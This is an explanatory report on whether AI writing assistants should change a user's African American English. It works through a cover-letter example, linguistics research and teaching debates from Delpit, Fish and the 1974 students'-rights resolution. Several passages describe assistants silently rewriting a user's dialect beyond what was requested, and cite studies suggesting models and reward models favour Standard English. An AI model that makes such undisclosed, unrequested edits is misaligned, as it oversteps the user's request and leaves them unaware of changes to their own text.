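# When, if ever, should an AI assistant try to change how a user expresses themselves?

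## What it means to change how someone expresses themselves

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write, shorten and correct a great deal of everyday prose, including emails, school essays and job applications. They sometimes change wording that the user never asked them to change. Whether they should is a new version of a question that teachers have argued over for more than fifty years: whether to correct the dialects that children bring from home or to respect them. The arguments can get fierce. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, announced that it would take more seriously the African American English (AAE) that most of its pupils used at home. AAE is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. Geoffrey Pullum's *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* recounts that within days journalists were besieging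 board members outside their houses.

The rest of this report returns to a less dramatic case. A user pastes a cover letter into an assistant and asks it only to cut the letter to 80 words. The letter contains the sentence "I been working with kids since 2019 and they parents trust me." Many readers will want to write "I have been" and "their parents". The first change adds a word and the second leaves the word count the same, so if the assistant makes them, it does so for some reason other than the request.

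### Dialect, register, style and framing

A dialect is a variety of a language that a region or community shares, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. A person's home dialect is the one they grew up speaking with family and community. Linguists use the word neutrally. Pullum compares calling African American English (AAE) a dialect of English to calling the white-tailed deer a kind of deer.

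Standard English is the variety that schools, offices and most publishers expect, and linguists treat it as one dialect among others, though one with an unusual history. Trudgill (1999), in *Standard English*, defines standardisation as determination, codification and stabilisation, roughly meaning that people settled on one variety, wrote down its rules and kept it stable. It has no accent of its own, since Scots, Americans and New Zealanders all speak it with different accents. Trudgill also insists that Standard English is not a style. Stubbs (1986) had instead described it as an intersection of dialectal and stylistic variation, rather than merely one or the other. The cover letter gives Stubbs some support, because employers expect Standard English there partly because of the kind of document it is.

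Register is the level of formality and type of wording that a speaker fits to a situation. "Kids" is more informal than "children", but both are Standard English. An assistant could swap one for the other without changing the applicant's dialect. It could also write "I have been working with kids", which changes the dialect but mostly keeps the register.

Style means a person's own habits of wording, rhythm and tone, whatever the dialect or register. The applicant here writes plainly, joining two claims with "and" and using no adjectives. Malcolm Keating's *Copyediting and Philosophy, Part 3* (Blog of the APA, 2026) quotes Pullum's account of style as choosing "between alternatives that the grammar makes available". This test is useful but doesn't always give a clear answer. Some AAE speakers say "have" before "been" only some of the time, so for them "I been" may be partly a stylistic choice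 within the dialect.

Framing is the choice of words or emphasis that conveys a view of the subject, such as calling a tax cut "tax relief". "They parents trust me" presents the work as a relationship with families. If the assistant changes this to "maintained high levels of parent satisfaction", the grammar is standard and the register suits a job application, but the new wording implies that the parents are customers, and the applicant may never have thought of them that way. A user skimming for errors would probably miss this change.

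### A dialect form or a slip?

A French speaker who calls London "Londres" hasn't made a mistake. Pullum argues that the same reasoning applies when two varieties differ only slightly. A form is correct in a dialect if it follows that dialect's rules, and both of the applicant's forms do.

In African American English, "they" can be used where Standard English uses "their", according to ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a University of Oregon reference list. For example, a speaker might say "they parents" instead of "their parents".

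"Been" is more complicated because AAE has both an ordinary unstressed form and a stressed one that linguists write as BIN (Neal, Whitmal and colleagues, 2020, *Investigation of the Effect of Contextual Factors on BIN Production in AAE*). Unstressed "been" is used like Standard English "have been", often without the "have", and can take a length of time, as in "Bruce been here for two days." Stressed BIN places the start of something, or the whole of it, in the distant past, and "Bruce BIN here for two days" is ungrammatical in AAE. The applicant wrote "since 2019", which suggests the unstressed word, so "I have been working" is a fair translation.

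Translating is riskier when the sentence has no date. "BIN" and "been" usually look identical on the page, but an applicant who writes "I BIN working with kids" means that they have done so for a long time, and "I have been working with kids" leaves that out. People have made worse mistakes with the word. Language Jones' *African American English and Cross Dialect Comprehension* (2018) describes a 1972 finding by the linguist William Labov, who gave white teachers in Harlem a scenario in which a child answers a question about homework with "I been did my homework". Most of them concluded that the child had not done it, when the child had finished it long before.

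The letter has no habitual "be", but it easily could. "I be helping them with homework" would mean that the applicant usually helps, whether or not they are helping right now. The rule for using "be" this way is too specific to be the result of careless typing. The *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS, an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages, explains that "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical because such pools are generally found there, but "The baptismal pool be behind the choir stands" is not, because a single pool stays in one place.

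A slip is different, because the writer meant one form and typed another, and would be glad to hear about it. "Parnets" is a slip in any dialect. But "they parents" can also be a slip by someone who meant to type "their," and "I been" can be "I've been" with the ending left off. Checking for consistency may not settle the question. A writer who uses "their" in one paragraph and "they" in the next may have slipped, or may speak AAE and use both, since speakers of every dialect vary. A third possibility is that this applicant speaks AAE but intended to write Standard English throughout, since many people code-switch, or move between dialects according to the setting. In that case, "they parents" follows a rule of AAE but still isn't what the applicant wanted.

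An assistant also can't tell from these forms who is writing. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, note that habitual "be" occurs in other English dialects and that people who don't speak African American English (AAE) often borrow it. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) points to an overlap between AAE features and Southern American English.

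In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) tested whether two small commercial models from 2025 could recognise AAE grammar. They asked the models whether each of 100 stretches of recorded interviews with AAE speakers contained any of five grammatical features, including habitual "be". Without step-by-step reasoning, both models caught nearly every real case, but on average about half of the features they reported weren't there. With reasoning switched on, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reports that were correct rose from 49% to 74%, and then to 85% when the model wrote its own instructions after a warning about false alarms. Larger and newer models probably do better still. But the five features included neither of the applicant's two forms, and spoken interviews contain no typing errors, so the experiment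 has little bearing on slips.

The same uncertainty exists within Standard English. Pullum asks whether one should write "a man who everyone seems to think will one day be king" or use "whom" instead. Dickens's usage favours "who", while Shakespeare's and Darwin's favours "whom". Pullum concludes that these writers follow two slightly different rules and that neither group is ignorant of grammar. An assistant that changes either version to the other is therefore choosing between rules rather than correcting an error.

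### Six ways to act on someone's wording

An assistant that has cut the letter to 80 words can respond to the sentence in several ways, which the table lists from least to most visible.

| Form | One reply to the cover letter |
|---|---|
| Answering in a different register | "Please find below the abridged version of your correspondence." (The letter keeps "I been" and "they parents".) |
| Recast | "You have been working with kids since 2019 and their parents trust you, so I kept that part." (The letter keeps the user's wording.) |
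| Silent rewrite | "Here is your letter at 80 words." (The letter now reads "I have been working with children since 2019, and their parents trust me.") |
| Flag | "Done. I left 'I been' and 'they parents' as you wrote them; some employers will expect 'I have been' and 'their parents'." |
| Explicit correction | "'They parents' is wrong here. It should be 'their parents', and 'I been' should be 'I have been'." |
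| Refusal to use the user's words | "I can't put 'they parents' in a cover letter. Please reword that line and I'll shorten the rest." |

The silent rewrite changes the text that the employer will read, and the user may never notice, whereas the flag is much easier to see but leaves the text as it was. Strictly speaking, the flag is an unrequested remark rather than a change, though a user who gets the same remark every day may not care about the distinction.

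Answering in a different register belongs on the list, even though it leaves the user's own words intact, because a reply also models how one is supposed to talk. Answering AAE in Standard English does the same with dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues had their models write the next turn in the recorded conversations, with no instruction about dialect. At least one of the five AAE features appeared in 5.0% to 7.5% of the generated turns, compared with 14% of the turns people had spoken, though the gap is approximate because there were only 100 spoken turns. Gemini with reasoning, which was the best at spotting AAE, produced the least of it.

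Matching the user isn't obviously better. Lucy and colleagues asked people in the United States whether suggested replies to messages should adapt to dialect, and similar shares answered "never" and "always". One participant thought some people would find it offensive for a system to speak in dialect. These were simple reply-suggestion tools that predate current assistants, but the disagreement is more about manners than technology, so better models won't settle it.

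The recast comes from language teaching, where researchers have long studied whether learners notice it. It corrects by example, so neither side has to acknowledge the correction. Explicit correction removes that option, and it can hurt. Basoah and colleagues, in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), found that Black users of AI writing tools felt frustrated, excluded and doubtful about their own writing when the tools marked African American English as incorrect. The wording in the table invites that reaction because it calls the phrase "wrong", when the assistant can know only that it isn't Standard English.

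### Requested, disclosed, reversible

People who complain that an assistant "changed my writing" may be objecting that they never asked for the change, that the assistant didn't tell them about it, or that they can't get the old version back. These problems are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

The wording of a user's request determines which changes it permits. "Cut this to 80 words" permits deletions and some rewording to combine sentences, but not the change to "their parents". "Make this sound professional" arguably does permit that change, and "clean this up" is ambiguous. Requests can also come from the operator, the business or developer that builds a product on an AI model and can give it standing instructions. A recruitment site, for example, might instruct the model to put every letter into Standard English, even though the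 letter's writer didn't request it.

An unrequested change is still unrequested when the assistant discloses it. If the assistant adds "I also changed two phrases to Standard English", the applicant knows about the change but didn't ask for it. Conversely, users often ask for Standard English and get it without a list of edits, which is mostly harmless.

Whether the user can undo a change depends largely on the software and the timing. In a chat window, the original letter is still there a few lines up. An email tool that overwrites the draft may keep no copy, and a note about the edits comes too late once the letter has reached the employer. Even in a chat window, the user has to notice a change before undoing it, and few people who ask for a shorter letter will compare the two versions line by line to find edits the assistant didn't mention.

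### Where an assistant's habits come from

An assistant can learn to replace "they parents" without an engineer writing a rule about it. A developer first trains a model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, most of it in Standard English. Many developers also publish a spec, a statement of how their models should behave; OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution both address unrequested edits. People, or other AI models working from written principles, then compare pairs of answers and mark which is better. The developer trains a reward model on those judgements so that it can score answers nobody has judged, and trains the assistant to produce answers that score well. For example, two versions of the cover letter might differ only in that one says "I been" and the other "I have been". If the judges usually pick the standard version in such pairs, the reward model will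 score that kind of edit highly and the assistant will learn to make it, whatever the user asked for.

There are signs that language models favor standard English over African American English (AAE). De Timmerman and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models gave lower scores to AAE-like answers. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), researchers gave six openly available models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes" and a choice of two continuations. Five of the six picked "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Over a larger set of AAE openings, however, one model, Gemma-3, chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time. Continuing a text is also a different task from editing one, so these results make silent rewrites of a user's letter more plausible but don't show how often they happen.

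### Four positions

People who agree on the linguistics still disagree about what the assistant should do with the applicant's sentence. Some teachers would want the assistant to offer the Standard English forms and explain them, because employers will judge the applicant by them. Others would want it to leave "I been" and "they parents" alone, because nothing is wrong with them and correction teaches people to be ashamed of how their families talk. People also disagree about unsolicited help. Some think the assistant should change only what the user asks it to change, whatever the dialect or reason. Others reply that a good helper tells people things they would want to know, and that an applicant about to send this letter might well want to know how an employer could read it.

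## The case for teaching and offering Standard English

A teacher can want a job applicant to write "their parents" without thinking that "they parents" is bad grammar. The teacher's reason is that employers and examiners judge writers by their language, and will probably keep doing so even if linguists object. Children whose parents speak something close to Standard English learn it at home. If a school declines to teach it, out of respect for every child's dialect, only the other children miss out on learning it. On this view, a policy that sounds egalitarian protects the advantage of people who already know the standard.

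Teaching Standard English doesn't require contempt for the home dialect. Kinloch (2005), in *Revisiting the Promise of Students' Right to Their Own Language*, quotes the poet June Jordan, who defended Black English all her life and still thought that Black children must become competent in "white English" for the sake of "self-preservation". Jordan added, in capitals, that nobody will teach children a new language by scorning their first one.

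### Delpit's argument

Lisa Delpit, a former first-grade teacher who became an education researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Silenced Dialogue* (1988). She was mostly addressing well-meaning people. Progressive teachers at the time had pupils write freely and edit each other's drafts, and tended to assume that the rules would come along later. Delpit, in *Lisa Delpit on Power and Pedagogy*, a set of extracts from the article, starts from five claims:

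1. Power operates in classrooms. Teachers have it over pupils, publishers and curriculum writers choose the picture of the world that pupils get, and schooling helps decide who gets which job.
2. Taking part in power has rules, which belong to what she calls the "culture of power". They cover how to talk, write, dress and deal with people.
3. These are the rules of the people who already have power, so middle-class children arrive at school knowing many of them.
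4. Someone from outside that culture learns the rules more easily if somebody states them.
5. People with power are often the least aware of it, or the least willing to admit it, while people without it tend to notice it most.

Delpit argues that teachers should state the rules explicitly, because people who share a culture pass on a great deal without spelling it out, and this stops working when the listener comes from somewhere else. She compares two reading programs. A progressive one taught the names of the letters "m" and "e", their sounds, how to write them and how they make "me", all in one lesson. Distar, a scripted program, spread the same material over about forty lessons. Delpit thinks Distar's pace would bore most children. But the single lesson mainly let children who already knew the material show it, and it made the rest look as if they needed remedial help before anyone had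 taught them anything.

The same thing can happen with grammar. A teacher may never explain when to write "their", because explaining it feels fussy or authoritarian, and then mark pupils down for writing "they". The last claim on the list explains why good teachers do this, since a rule you absorbed at the age of three doesn't feel like a rule.

Cynthia Peters, an adult education teacher, quotes Delpit's conclusion that acting as if power didn't exist does nothing to change it, and that telling students it doesn't matter how they write sets them up to fail. Delpit says she tells her own students that their language is "unique and wonderful" but that there is also a "political power game", which they can join only by learning to play it. Peters also quotes a parent who told a school that the children already knew how to be Black, and that the school's job was to teach them to succeed in the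 white man's world.

Delpit wants pupils to learn the codes by using them for a purpose, and she rejects teaching what she calls "hollow, inane, decontextualized subskills." Some readers nevertheless took her argument as a call to return to grammar drills. She also wants pupils to learn that the codes are arbitrary and to understand whose interests they serve. Education Week (1996) reported her view that Standard English isn't necessarily a better way to talk, and that Black dialect may sometimes be the better rhetorical choice. In an interview with Miner in *Teachers, Culture, and Power*, she proposed that no African American should get a doctorate without being able to write the dissertation in a form suitable for *Jet*, a magazine with a mass Black readership.

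### Why correcting children all the time doesn't work

Someone can believe that children need Standard English without having to correct every departure from it. Delpit argues in *Delpit on Language Diversity and Learning* that constant correction makes people monitor their speech, and that heavy monitoring makes it hard to talk at all.

To demonstrate this, she teaches trainee teachers a made-up dialect that adds "iz" after the first consonant or consonant cluster of every syllable, so that "apple" becomes "iz-ap-piz-le". After some practice, she asks them to tell a partner in this dialect why they decided to become teachers, and walks around insisting that they stick to it. Most manage a few halting words, then go silent or switch to ordinary English, usually to complain about her.

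Delpit's exercise is a good one, but it proves less than she wants. The trainees were using a rule they had learned minutes earlier and would have struggled even without being corrected. There was no comparison group that practised "iz" without correction. The exercise also tests speech, which leaves no time to stop and think, whereas someone revising a cover letter has plenty of time. It does show fairly vividly how hard it is to attend to form and meaning at once, which a child has to do when corrected in the middle of a story.

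Correction can also fail because the child doesn't want to sound like the teacher. Delpit, in *Ebonics and Culturally Responsive Instruction*, describes Sharon Nelson-Barber's research on Pima children, whose English was closest to their teachers' in the first three grades but moved sharply toward the local dialect by fourth grade. The children could still produce the more standard forms, so more instruction in them wouldn't have changed much. Nelson-Barber argues that the children shifted because, by eight or nine, they knew which group they belonged to and how much it mattered to their well-being. Delpit suggests that they may also have noticed what the school thought of their community. She adds that telling a child that the family's way of talking is wrong insults the family.

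Her alternatives mostly avoid correcting the child's own speech. Pupils write dictionaries that translate between their language and Standard English. Small children make puppets talk like television superheroes, many of whom speak almost absurdly correct English. Older children put on a daily news show and debate whether the television newsreader Walter Cronkite would have phrased something that way.

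### Fish's stronger claim

Stanley Fish, a literary scholar, argued that a writing course should teach grammar and rhetoric "and nothing else". In *What Should Colleges Teach?* (2009), the first of three *New York Times* columns, he describes grading papers by graduate students in literature who could write only about six words before their syntax went wrong. These students were also teaching the college's writing courses. Fish asked for the lesson plans of all 104 sections and found that only four emphasized the craft of writing. The other hundred spent much of their time on novels, films and subjects such as racism and immigration.

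Fish's third column took on the political objection. Two education writers, Patricia Dunn and Kenneth Lindblom, had argued that teachers who present handbook grammar as the only correct kind are cooperating with a discriminatory system of power. *Teaching "grammar" versus teaching rhetoric* (Cecire, 2009) reproduces Fish's answer, which grants most of this. Fish says the standard may well be a device for protecting the status quo, and that this is a reason to teach it to students who must live in "the world as it now is". The reply is clever because it uses the critics' best premise against them, since the more power the standard has, the greater the disadvantage to students who lack it.

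Fish also advised teachers on how to answer students who insist on their right to their own language. Baishya (2010), in *Getting on with it?*, quotes his advice to agree, say "I'm here to teach you another one," and get on with it. Baishya objects that this treats languages as sealed off from each other, when students bring a whole world into the classroom and good teaching changes both sides. Young (2010), in *Should Writer's Use They Own English?*, argues that the problem is the attitudes of people who judge others' language. Fish could accept both points and still say that a writing teacher has only fourteen weeks, which isn't enough time to change employers' attitudes.

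A more damaging problem is that Fish's evidence has little to do with dialect. Students who lose control of a sentence after six words would lose control of it in AAE too. One exercise that Cecire quotes with approval has students expand "Jane likes cake" to a hundred words without losing control of the structure, then explain what each word is doing. It's a good exercise, and it would work just as well starting from "Jane like cake". Fish makes a strong case for teaching people how sentences work, but his case for Standard English rests only on the claim that readers will penalize writers who don't use it. Delpit had already made that claim, with more attention to how students learn.

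Delpit and Fish also disagree about what to tell the student. Delpit thinks the lesson should include the fact that the rules are arbitrary, while Fish thinks a writing class that spends its time on who benefits from them has started teaching something other than writing.

### Adding the standard without replacing the dialect

Both of them want students to end up with two ways of writing. The usual classroom method is contrastive analysis, which means putting equivalent sentences from two dialects side by side and working out the rule each one follows. Pupils then practise code-switching between the dialects. *What do we do about student grammar* (Wheeler, 2006) describes how the teacher Rachel Swords used both techniques with seven- and eight-year-olds in urban Virginia. The paper's full title includes the complaint the method is meant to answer, about "all those missing -ed's and -s's".

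Here is how it handles one of the missing -s's:

| African American English | Standard English |
|---|---|
| She work at the camp every summer. | She works at the camp every summer. |

The teacher asks what changed, and the pupils identify the verb. Then they try other subjects. In the AAE column, the verb can keep the same form throughout, as in "I work, you work, she work". In the Standard English column, it takes an -s only after "he", "she", "it" or a singular noun. Both sentences mean the same thing, and the -s adds no information here because "she" is already singular. Finally, the pupils decide where each sentence belongs. The AAE sentence might suit a character's dialogue in a story, and the Standard English one a report for the principal.

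A teacher who only adds the -s in red pen implies that the child forgot it, when the child was following the rule of their own dialect. A child who concludes that verbs generally need an -s may start adding it in the wrong places, as in "they works". Contrastive analysis gives the child an accurate account of both dialects' rules, which is more or less what Delpit asked for. Researchers have also tried to measure whether it improves children's writing.

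The method doesn't require much linguistics. In Miner's interview, Delpit describes Martha Demientieff, a Native Alaskan teacher in a small village, who divided a bulletin board into "Our Heritage Language" and "Formal English". She filled the first half with phrases from her students' writing and spent a long time discussing with them how good the language felt and how much it could express. She turned to the other half only after that, and explained that some people would judge them by it. Her students later held a formal dinner where they could speak only Formal English, and a picnic where they couldn't speak it at all.

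### Ann Arbor and Oakland

This fairly mild idea twice became a public controversy in the United States, and both times many people got the impression that schools would teach AAE instead of Standard English.

The first case came from Ann Arbor, Michigan, where Black children from a low-income housing project sued the school district because their school was failing to teach them to read. In 1979 Judge Charles Joiner ruled for them under the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974, a federal law that requires schools to take appropriate action against language barriers. He found that the district hadn't helped its teachers recognize the children's home language and take it into account when teaching them to read Standard English, and he ordered it to produce a plan for doing so. The children wanted to learn to read Standard English. They hadn't asked for anyone to teach AAE, teach in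 it or set up a bilingual program, and the ruling didn't require any of those things.

The Oakland resolution of December 1996 was more ambitious and much worse written. It declared that Ebonics, the board's name for AAE, was the primary language of the district's Black pupils and not a dialect of English, described African language systems as "genetically based", and called for instruction in the pupils' primary language. Its stated purposes were to maintain that language and to help the pupils master English. In January 1997 the board removed the genetic wording and clarified that teachers were to move pupils from the language they brought to school toward proficiency in English. Neither version required schools to teach Ebonics to children who didn't already speak it, and both kept Standard English as a goal.

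Delpit's interview with Valentine in *Lessons From Home* makes the board's aim sound almost ordinary. She says the effort began with an Oakland teacher named Carrie Secret, who had her pupils listen to recorded sermons, discuss the vocabulary and perform them. The children watched videotapes of their performances, picked out the features of Ebonics and then performed the sermons again in Standard English. Secret never told them that their language was wrong. She said "That's how it's said in Ebonics" and asked for a translation. According to Delpit, these children came from poor families and did well on every assessment, and the board wanted the rest of the city's children to have what they had. One gifted teacher's class isn't much evidence for a citywide policy, since Secret might have got good results with almost any method, but her method was plainly meant to teach Standard English.

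### What this means for the cover letter

Delpit uses the term "gatekeeping points" for the places where institutions screen people out, such as exams and college admissions. A job application is another. She told Miner that teachers shortchange students when they refuse to prepare them for a biased admissions test because they would rather teach real reading and thinking. An assistant that leaves "I been" and "they parents" in the letter without comment, out of respect, looks a lot like those teachers. The applicant may not get the job and will almost certainly never hear why. Reading one unwanted sentence from an assistant is a tiny burden by comparison.

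The standard forms also wouldn't make the letter fake, because white middle-class applicants don't talk like their cover letters either. In the same interview, Delpit prefers the term "edited English" because the language of books has been edited and nobody speaks exactly that way.

On this view, the assistant should at least mention "I have been" and "their parents", say that some employers will expect them, and perhaps supply a second version of the letter that uses them. Someone who follows Delpit would also make clear that the applicant's own forms aren't mistakes, while someone who follows Fish might give the standard forms without commentary.

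AI also makes it easier to write in Standard English, which used to take years of schooling or a friend willing to proofread. In *The Tower of B\[A.I.\]bel is a Flawed Building*, Webb-Davies points out that language models make it almost effortless, and argues that it's rational and ethical for people whom institutions have long judged for their English to use them. She would much prefer that institutions stopped demanding the standard, but she sees AI as a way of coping for as long as they do. She says that staff and students admit to her after talks that they already use it this way, but keep quiet about it at work because colleagues might accuse them of cheating. These people chose to approach a sympathetic speaker, so their accounts don't show how common the experience is. Still, it's hard to dispute that AI has made the standard easier to produce, since anyone with a phone can now turn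 a paragraph of AAE into Standard English in a few seconds.

However, Delpit was arguing for teaching a skill, and an assistant that rewrites an applicant's paragraph in Standard English provides only the paragraph. The applicant won't have the assistant's help when the employer interviews them.

### Telling people the rule and changing their text

Delpit's argument supports telling the applicant about the standard forms. It gives much less support to putting them into the letter unasked, and it counts against doing so silently. She complained that progressive classrooms held students to rules nobody had told them about, which left the older ones feeling that there were, in her words, "secrets being kept". A silent rewrite also hides the rules from the applicant, who then writes "they parents" again in the email confirming the interview. A recast is only slightly better, because it relies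 on the kind of hint that Delpit says outsiders are likely to miss.

A person who needs a job this week may have no use for a grammar lesson, which is a decent argument for supplying the finished sentence alongside the note. It doesn't justify hiding the change, since the assistant can tell the user about it in about ten words.

Delpit's most persuasive stories are also about people who had asked for formal instruction. In *The Silenced Dialogue*, a Black doctoral student is furious because he came to a writing class for structure and "the more formal language", and the teacher had the students correct each other's papers instead. She told Miner about a group of Black veterans who wanted their teacher to give them the rules of grammar and punctuation, and who got angry when the teacher kept insisting on helping them find their voice. Both teachers overrode what their students said they wanted.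 An assistant that converts a letter to Standard English when the user asked only for it to be 80 words long similarly overrides the user, though by imposing Standard English instead of withholding instruction in it. Delpit's remedy was to consult the adults concerned, which an assistant can do by asking the user.

Easy access to Standard English strengthens this point. In 1988, a pupil whose teacher wouldn't explain it might have had nowhere else to learn it, so the teacher's silence withheld it. The applicant can get it by typing one more line to the assistant. The only thing that could stop them is not knowing that an employer might care, and the assistant can tell them that without changing the letter.

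Schools also have a mandate that an assistant lacks. The state sends children to them to learn, and in Ann Arbor a judge ruled that the district had a legal duty to teach the children in the case to read Standard English. The applicant has not enrolled in a class. And while a teacher sees a pupil's writing a few times a week, an assistant built into a phone or an email program may see nearly all of it, including messages to a cousin, where no one is judging the writer's English. A good teacher might comment once on "they parents" in the cover letter, but an assistant that repeated the comment on every message would be correcting the user constantly, which Delpit warns makes people stop talking.

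## The case for leaving home dialects alone

In April 1974 the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an association of American college writing teachers, voted 79 to 20 to affirm students' right to "their own patterns and varieties of language". Colleges had begun admitting many more Black and working-class students, and their teachers disagreed about how to respond to the way these students wrote. *Students' Right to Their Own Language* (1974) consists of the short resolution and a long, much less fierce background statement. In the resolution, the teachers wrote that any claim that a dialect is unacceptable amounts to one social group's attempt to dominate another, and that such claims lead to "immoral advice for humans".

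### What the teachers agreed to in 1974

The committee wrote the background statement to ground the resolution in linguistics. One of its examples, "they flowers", is close to the applicant's own phrase. The committee noted that "their flowers" has more prestige, but held that this kind of prestige comes from outside the dialect. Standard English began as the dialect of London, which gained more prestige than the others because politics and trade were centred there. The committee also argued that a child who reads "Phillip's mother is in Chicago" aloud as "Phillip mother in Chicago" has read the sentence correctly, because the child has understood it and put it into another dialect.

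The committee went too far when it claimed that the dialects of a language differ only in surface features that don't affect meaning. It offered "he be" as another American dialect's way of saying "he is", which overlooks the habitual meaning of "be" in AAE. The Harlem teachers who misread "I been did my homework" also missed a difference in meaning. If dialects differed only on the surface, an assistant could convert one into another without losing anything. A better defence of AAE is that it has forms, such as stressed BIN, that Standard English can't match with a single word.

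The committee was surprisingly relaxed about editing for print. It pointed out that secretaries and technical writers already fix the writing of executives and engineers, and it quoted a 1971 notice in *QST*, a magazine for amateur radio operators, which offered contributors an editing staff who could "pretty up the words". When the occasion demanded the "cosmetic features" of polite writing, the committee said, somebody else could supply them. An AI assistant gives nearly everyone an editing staff like *QST*'s, so the 1974 statement gives no reason to refuse a user who asks for help with Standard English. Making such changes unasked is harder to defend, because *QST* told its contributors what the editors would do.

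The committee's advice about jobs was also milder than its reputation. It said teachers must tell students preparing for work that involves formal writing that employers will expect "edited American English", its term for the standard written form. Teachers should help these students learn that form without punishing them for using another. The committee also thought that employers cared about the wrong things. It argued that a plumber who can sweat a joint can be forgiven for confusing "set" and "sat", and that a programmer needs Fortran more than edited English. It observed that some jobs closed to speakers of nonstandard dialects were seldom closed to those who were white. It hoped that its students would become employers and hire with better attitudes. Most of the students of 1974 have since retired, and many employers still expect edited American English.

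CCCC's parent body, the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), passed a resolution that November affirming the same right but leaving out the sentences about domination and immoral advice (NCTE, 1974). NCTE added that teachers should give students "the opportunity" to learn the conventions of edited written English. A student can turn down an opportunity, so this wording comes fairly close to Delpit's position. Both bodies reaffirmed the CCCC statement in 2003 (NCTE, 2003), and the CCCC *Language Policy Committee* web page still lists it as a guideline.

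### Sledd, Smitherman and the idea of a right

Other writers rejected the compromise that the 1974 teachers had left open, in which pupils would keep their home dialect and add Standard English. Its supporters called this bidialectalism. James Sledd, a linguist at the University of Texas, had attacked it in a 1969 *English Journal* article titled "Bi-Dialectalism: The Linguistics of White Supremacy". He argued that the bidialectalists treated white prejudice as fixed and made Black children adapt to it. If AAE is as good a dialect as any other, the main reason left for teaching its speakers to talk differently is that powerful people dislike how they talk now, and a school that teaches them to do so for that reason gives in to the dislike on their behalf.

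This is a serious problem for Fish, who grants that the standard may protect the status quo and wants to teach it anyway. It is less of a problem for Delpit, who tells pupils that the rules are arbitrary and whom they serve, because people can learn the rules of a system they intend to change. Other defenders of the standard were blunter than either. In *Comment and Response*, a later exchange with Sledd, Farrell wanted schools to require Standard English of every child and to fail those who didn't learn it.

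Geneva Smitherman, a linguist who worked on the 1974 resolution, put the case in terms of rights. Kinloch quotes her describing the task as a campaign for "the wider social legitimacy of all languages and dialects". In 1987 Smitherman was still calling it unfinished business. She also thought Standard English had its uses. Texas Observer's *Race, Class, and Talking Proper* reports that she called it "the language of wider communication", a less judgmental name that describes what the dialect is good for without implying that the others are defective.

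It isn't obvious what a right to a language would protect. Bruch and Marback (2002), in *Race, Literacy, and the Value of Rights Rhetoric in Composition Studies*, compare it to free speech and argue that it must hold wherever it doesn't interfere with the rights of others. On this view, a school that respects students' use of AAE at home but grades them on their Standard English has not recognised a right at all. Among the critics of the resolution they discuss, Anne Berthoff dismissed the talk of rights as "sloganeering", and Smith held that students have a right only to learn language that will have the proper effect on their audience.

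Smith's version lets the audience decide, so an applicant has no claim to "they parents" if the employer dislikes it. Free speech doesn't depend on the audience's approval, though it doesn't oblige anyone to enjoy what they hear. Similarly, a right to use "they parents" wouldn't get the applicant the job, but it would give other people, including whoever edits the letter, a reason to leave the phrase alone.

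### Mixing dialects on purpose

Young wrote his 2010 reply to Fish in a blend of AAE and academic prose, and its title contains the applicant's possessive "they". He uses the term code-meshing for combining dialects in one text, including in formal writing. Fish would have students translate their own speech into Standard English on a chalkboard and put only the translation on paper, while Young wants both on the paper. He likes the literary scholar Gerald Graff's advice that students make a point in technical language and then make it again as they would to their mothers. When Fish asks who could object to learning a second language, Young has a good answer: if Fish meant it, everybody would be learning everybody's dialect.

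In an earlier article, Young had criticised Wheeler and Swords, whose classroom method depends on code-switching, for advising teachers not to mention race when they explain it. He found this strange advice for teachers whose examples came from AAE. His alternative was "copping enough standard English to really make yo' AAE be Da Bomb". So Young isn't against learning standard English, and his own writing course would teach some of it, along with punctuation, but he objects to keeping it separate from AAE.

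In the 2010 essay, Young collects examples from public life to show that people already mesh. Senator Chuck Grassley scolded President Obama on Twitter in a mixture of text-message spelling, standard grammar and what Young calls loud-talking, an African American way of insulting an authority figure indirectly. A real estate agent told the *Washington Post* that she felt she had "been punked", and a *New York Times* columnist picked up the word. Kermit Campbell blended dialects throughout an academic book about college writing.

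These examples show that readers tolerate mixing from a senator, a columnist and a professor, but they may be less forgiving of someone applying for a childcare job. Several of the examples are also borrowed words. Most readers find "punked" lively, but many see "they parents" as a mistake. Young acknowledges that status matters, remarking that white men reach high office with shaky grammar while other people lose jobs over theirs.

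An application letter that says "they parents" in one line and "I look forward to hearing from you" in another may look inconsistent, and an assistant that edits for consistency will change the first line to match the second. If the applicant was code-meshing, or mixing dialects on purpose, that edit removes the point of the sentence. Converting the rest of the letter to African American English would undo the mix just as completely.

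### When the standard isn't enough

Flores and Rosa (2015) argue in *Undoing Appropriateness* that people hear racialised speakers, those whom a society marks out by race, as deficient even when those speakers use Standard English. They attribute this to a "white listening subject", a habit of perception that runs through a society rather than any particular white listener. Their argument casts doubt on an assumption in the case for Standard English, that an employer who reads "their parents" will treat the applicant like anyone else who writes it.

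One of Flores and Rosa's examples comes from H. Samy Alim's research in a mostly Black high school near San Francisco. A teacher there told Alim that one of her few goals for the year was to get pupils to stop saying "he was" and "she was", both of which are standard. Alim suggested that she meant "they was". She agreed, but then complained again that pupils thought "she was" was correct. Flores and Rosa infer that she heard standard forms as errors because Black students were using them. She may instead have explained herself badly, since she also said that "everything just 'was'", which sounds like a muddled complaint about pupils who use "was" with every subject.

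Their other case, which is harder to explain away, is Estela, a Mexican American doctoral student in Spanish literature who grew up speaking Spanish and English. Some of her professors called her Spanish "limited" and ranked it below that of English speakers who had learned Spanish as a second language. When asked what was wrong with it, they could give few details. But most of them thought her written work quite competent, so her case is better evidence about speech than about letters. An employer reading a letter would also have to guess the writer's race from a name or an address.

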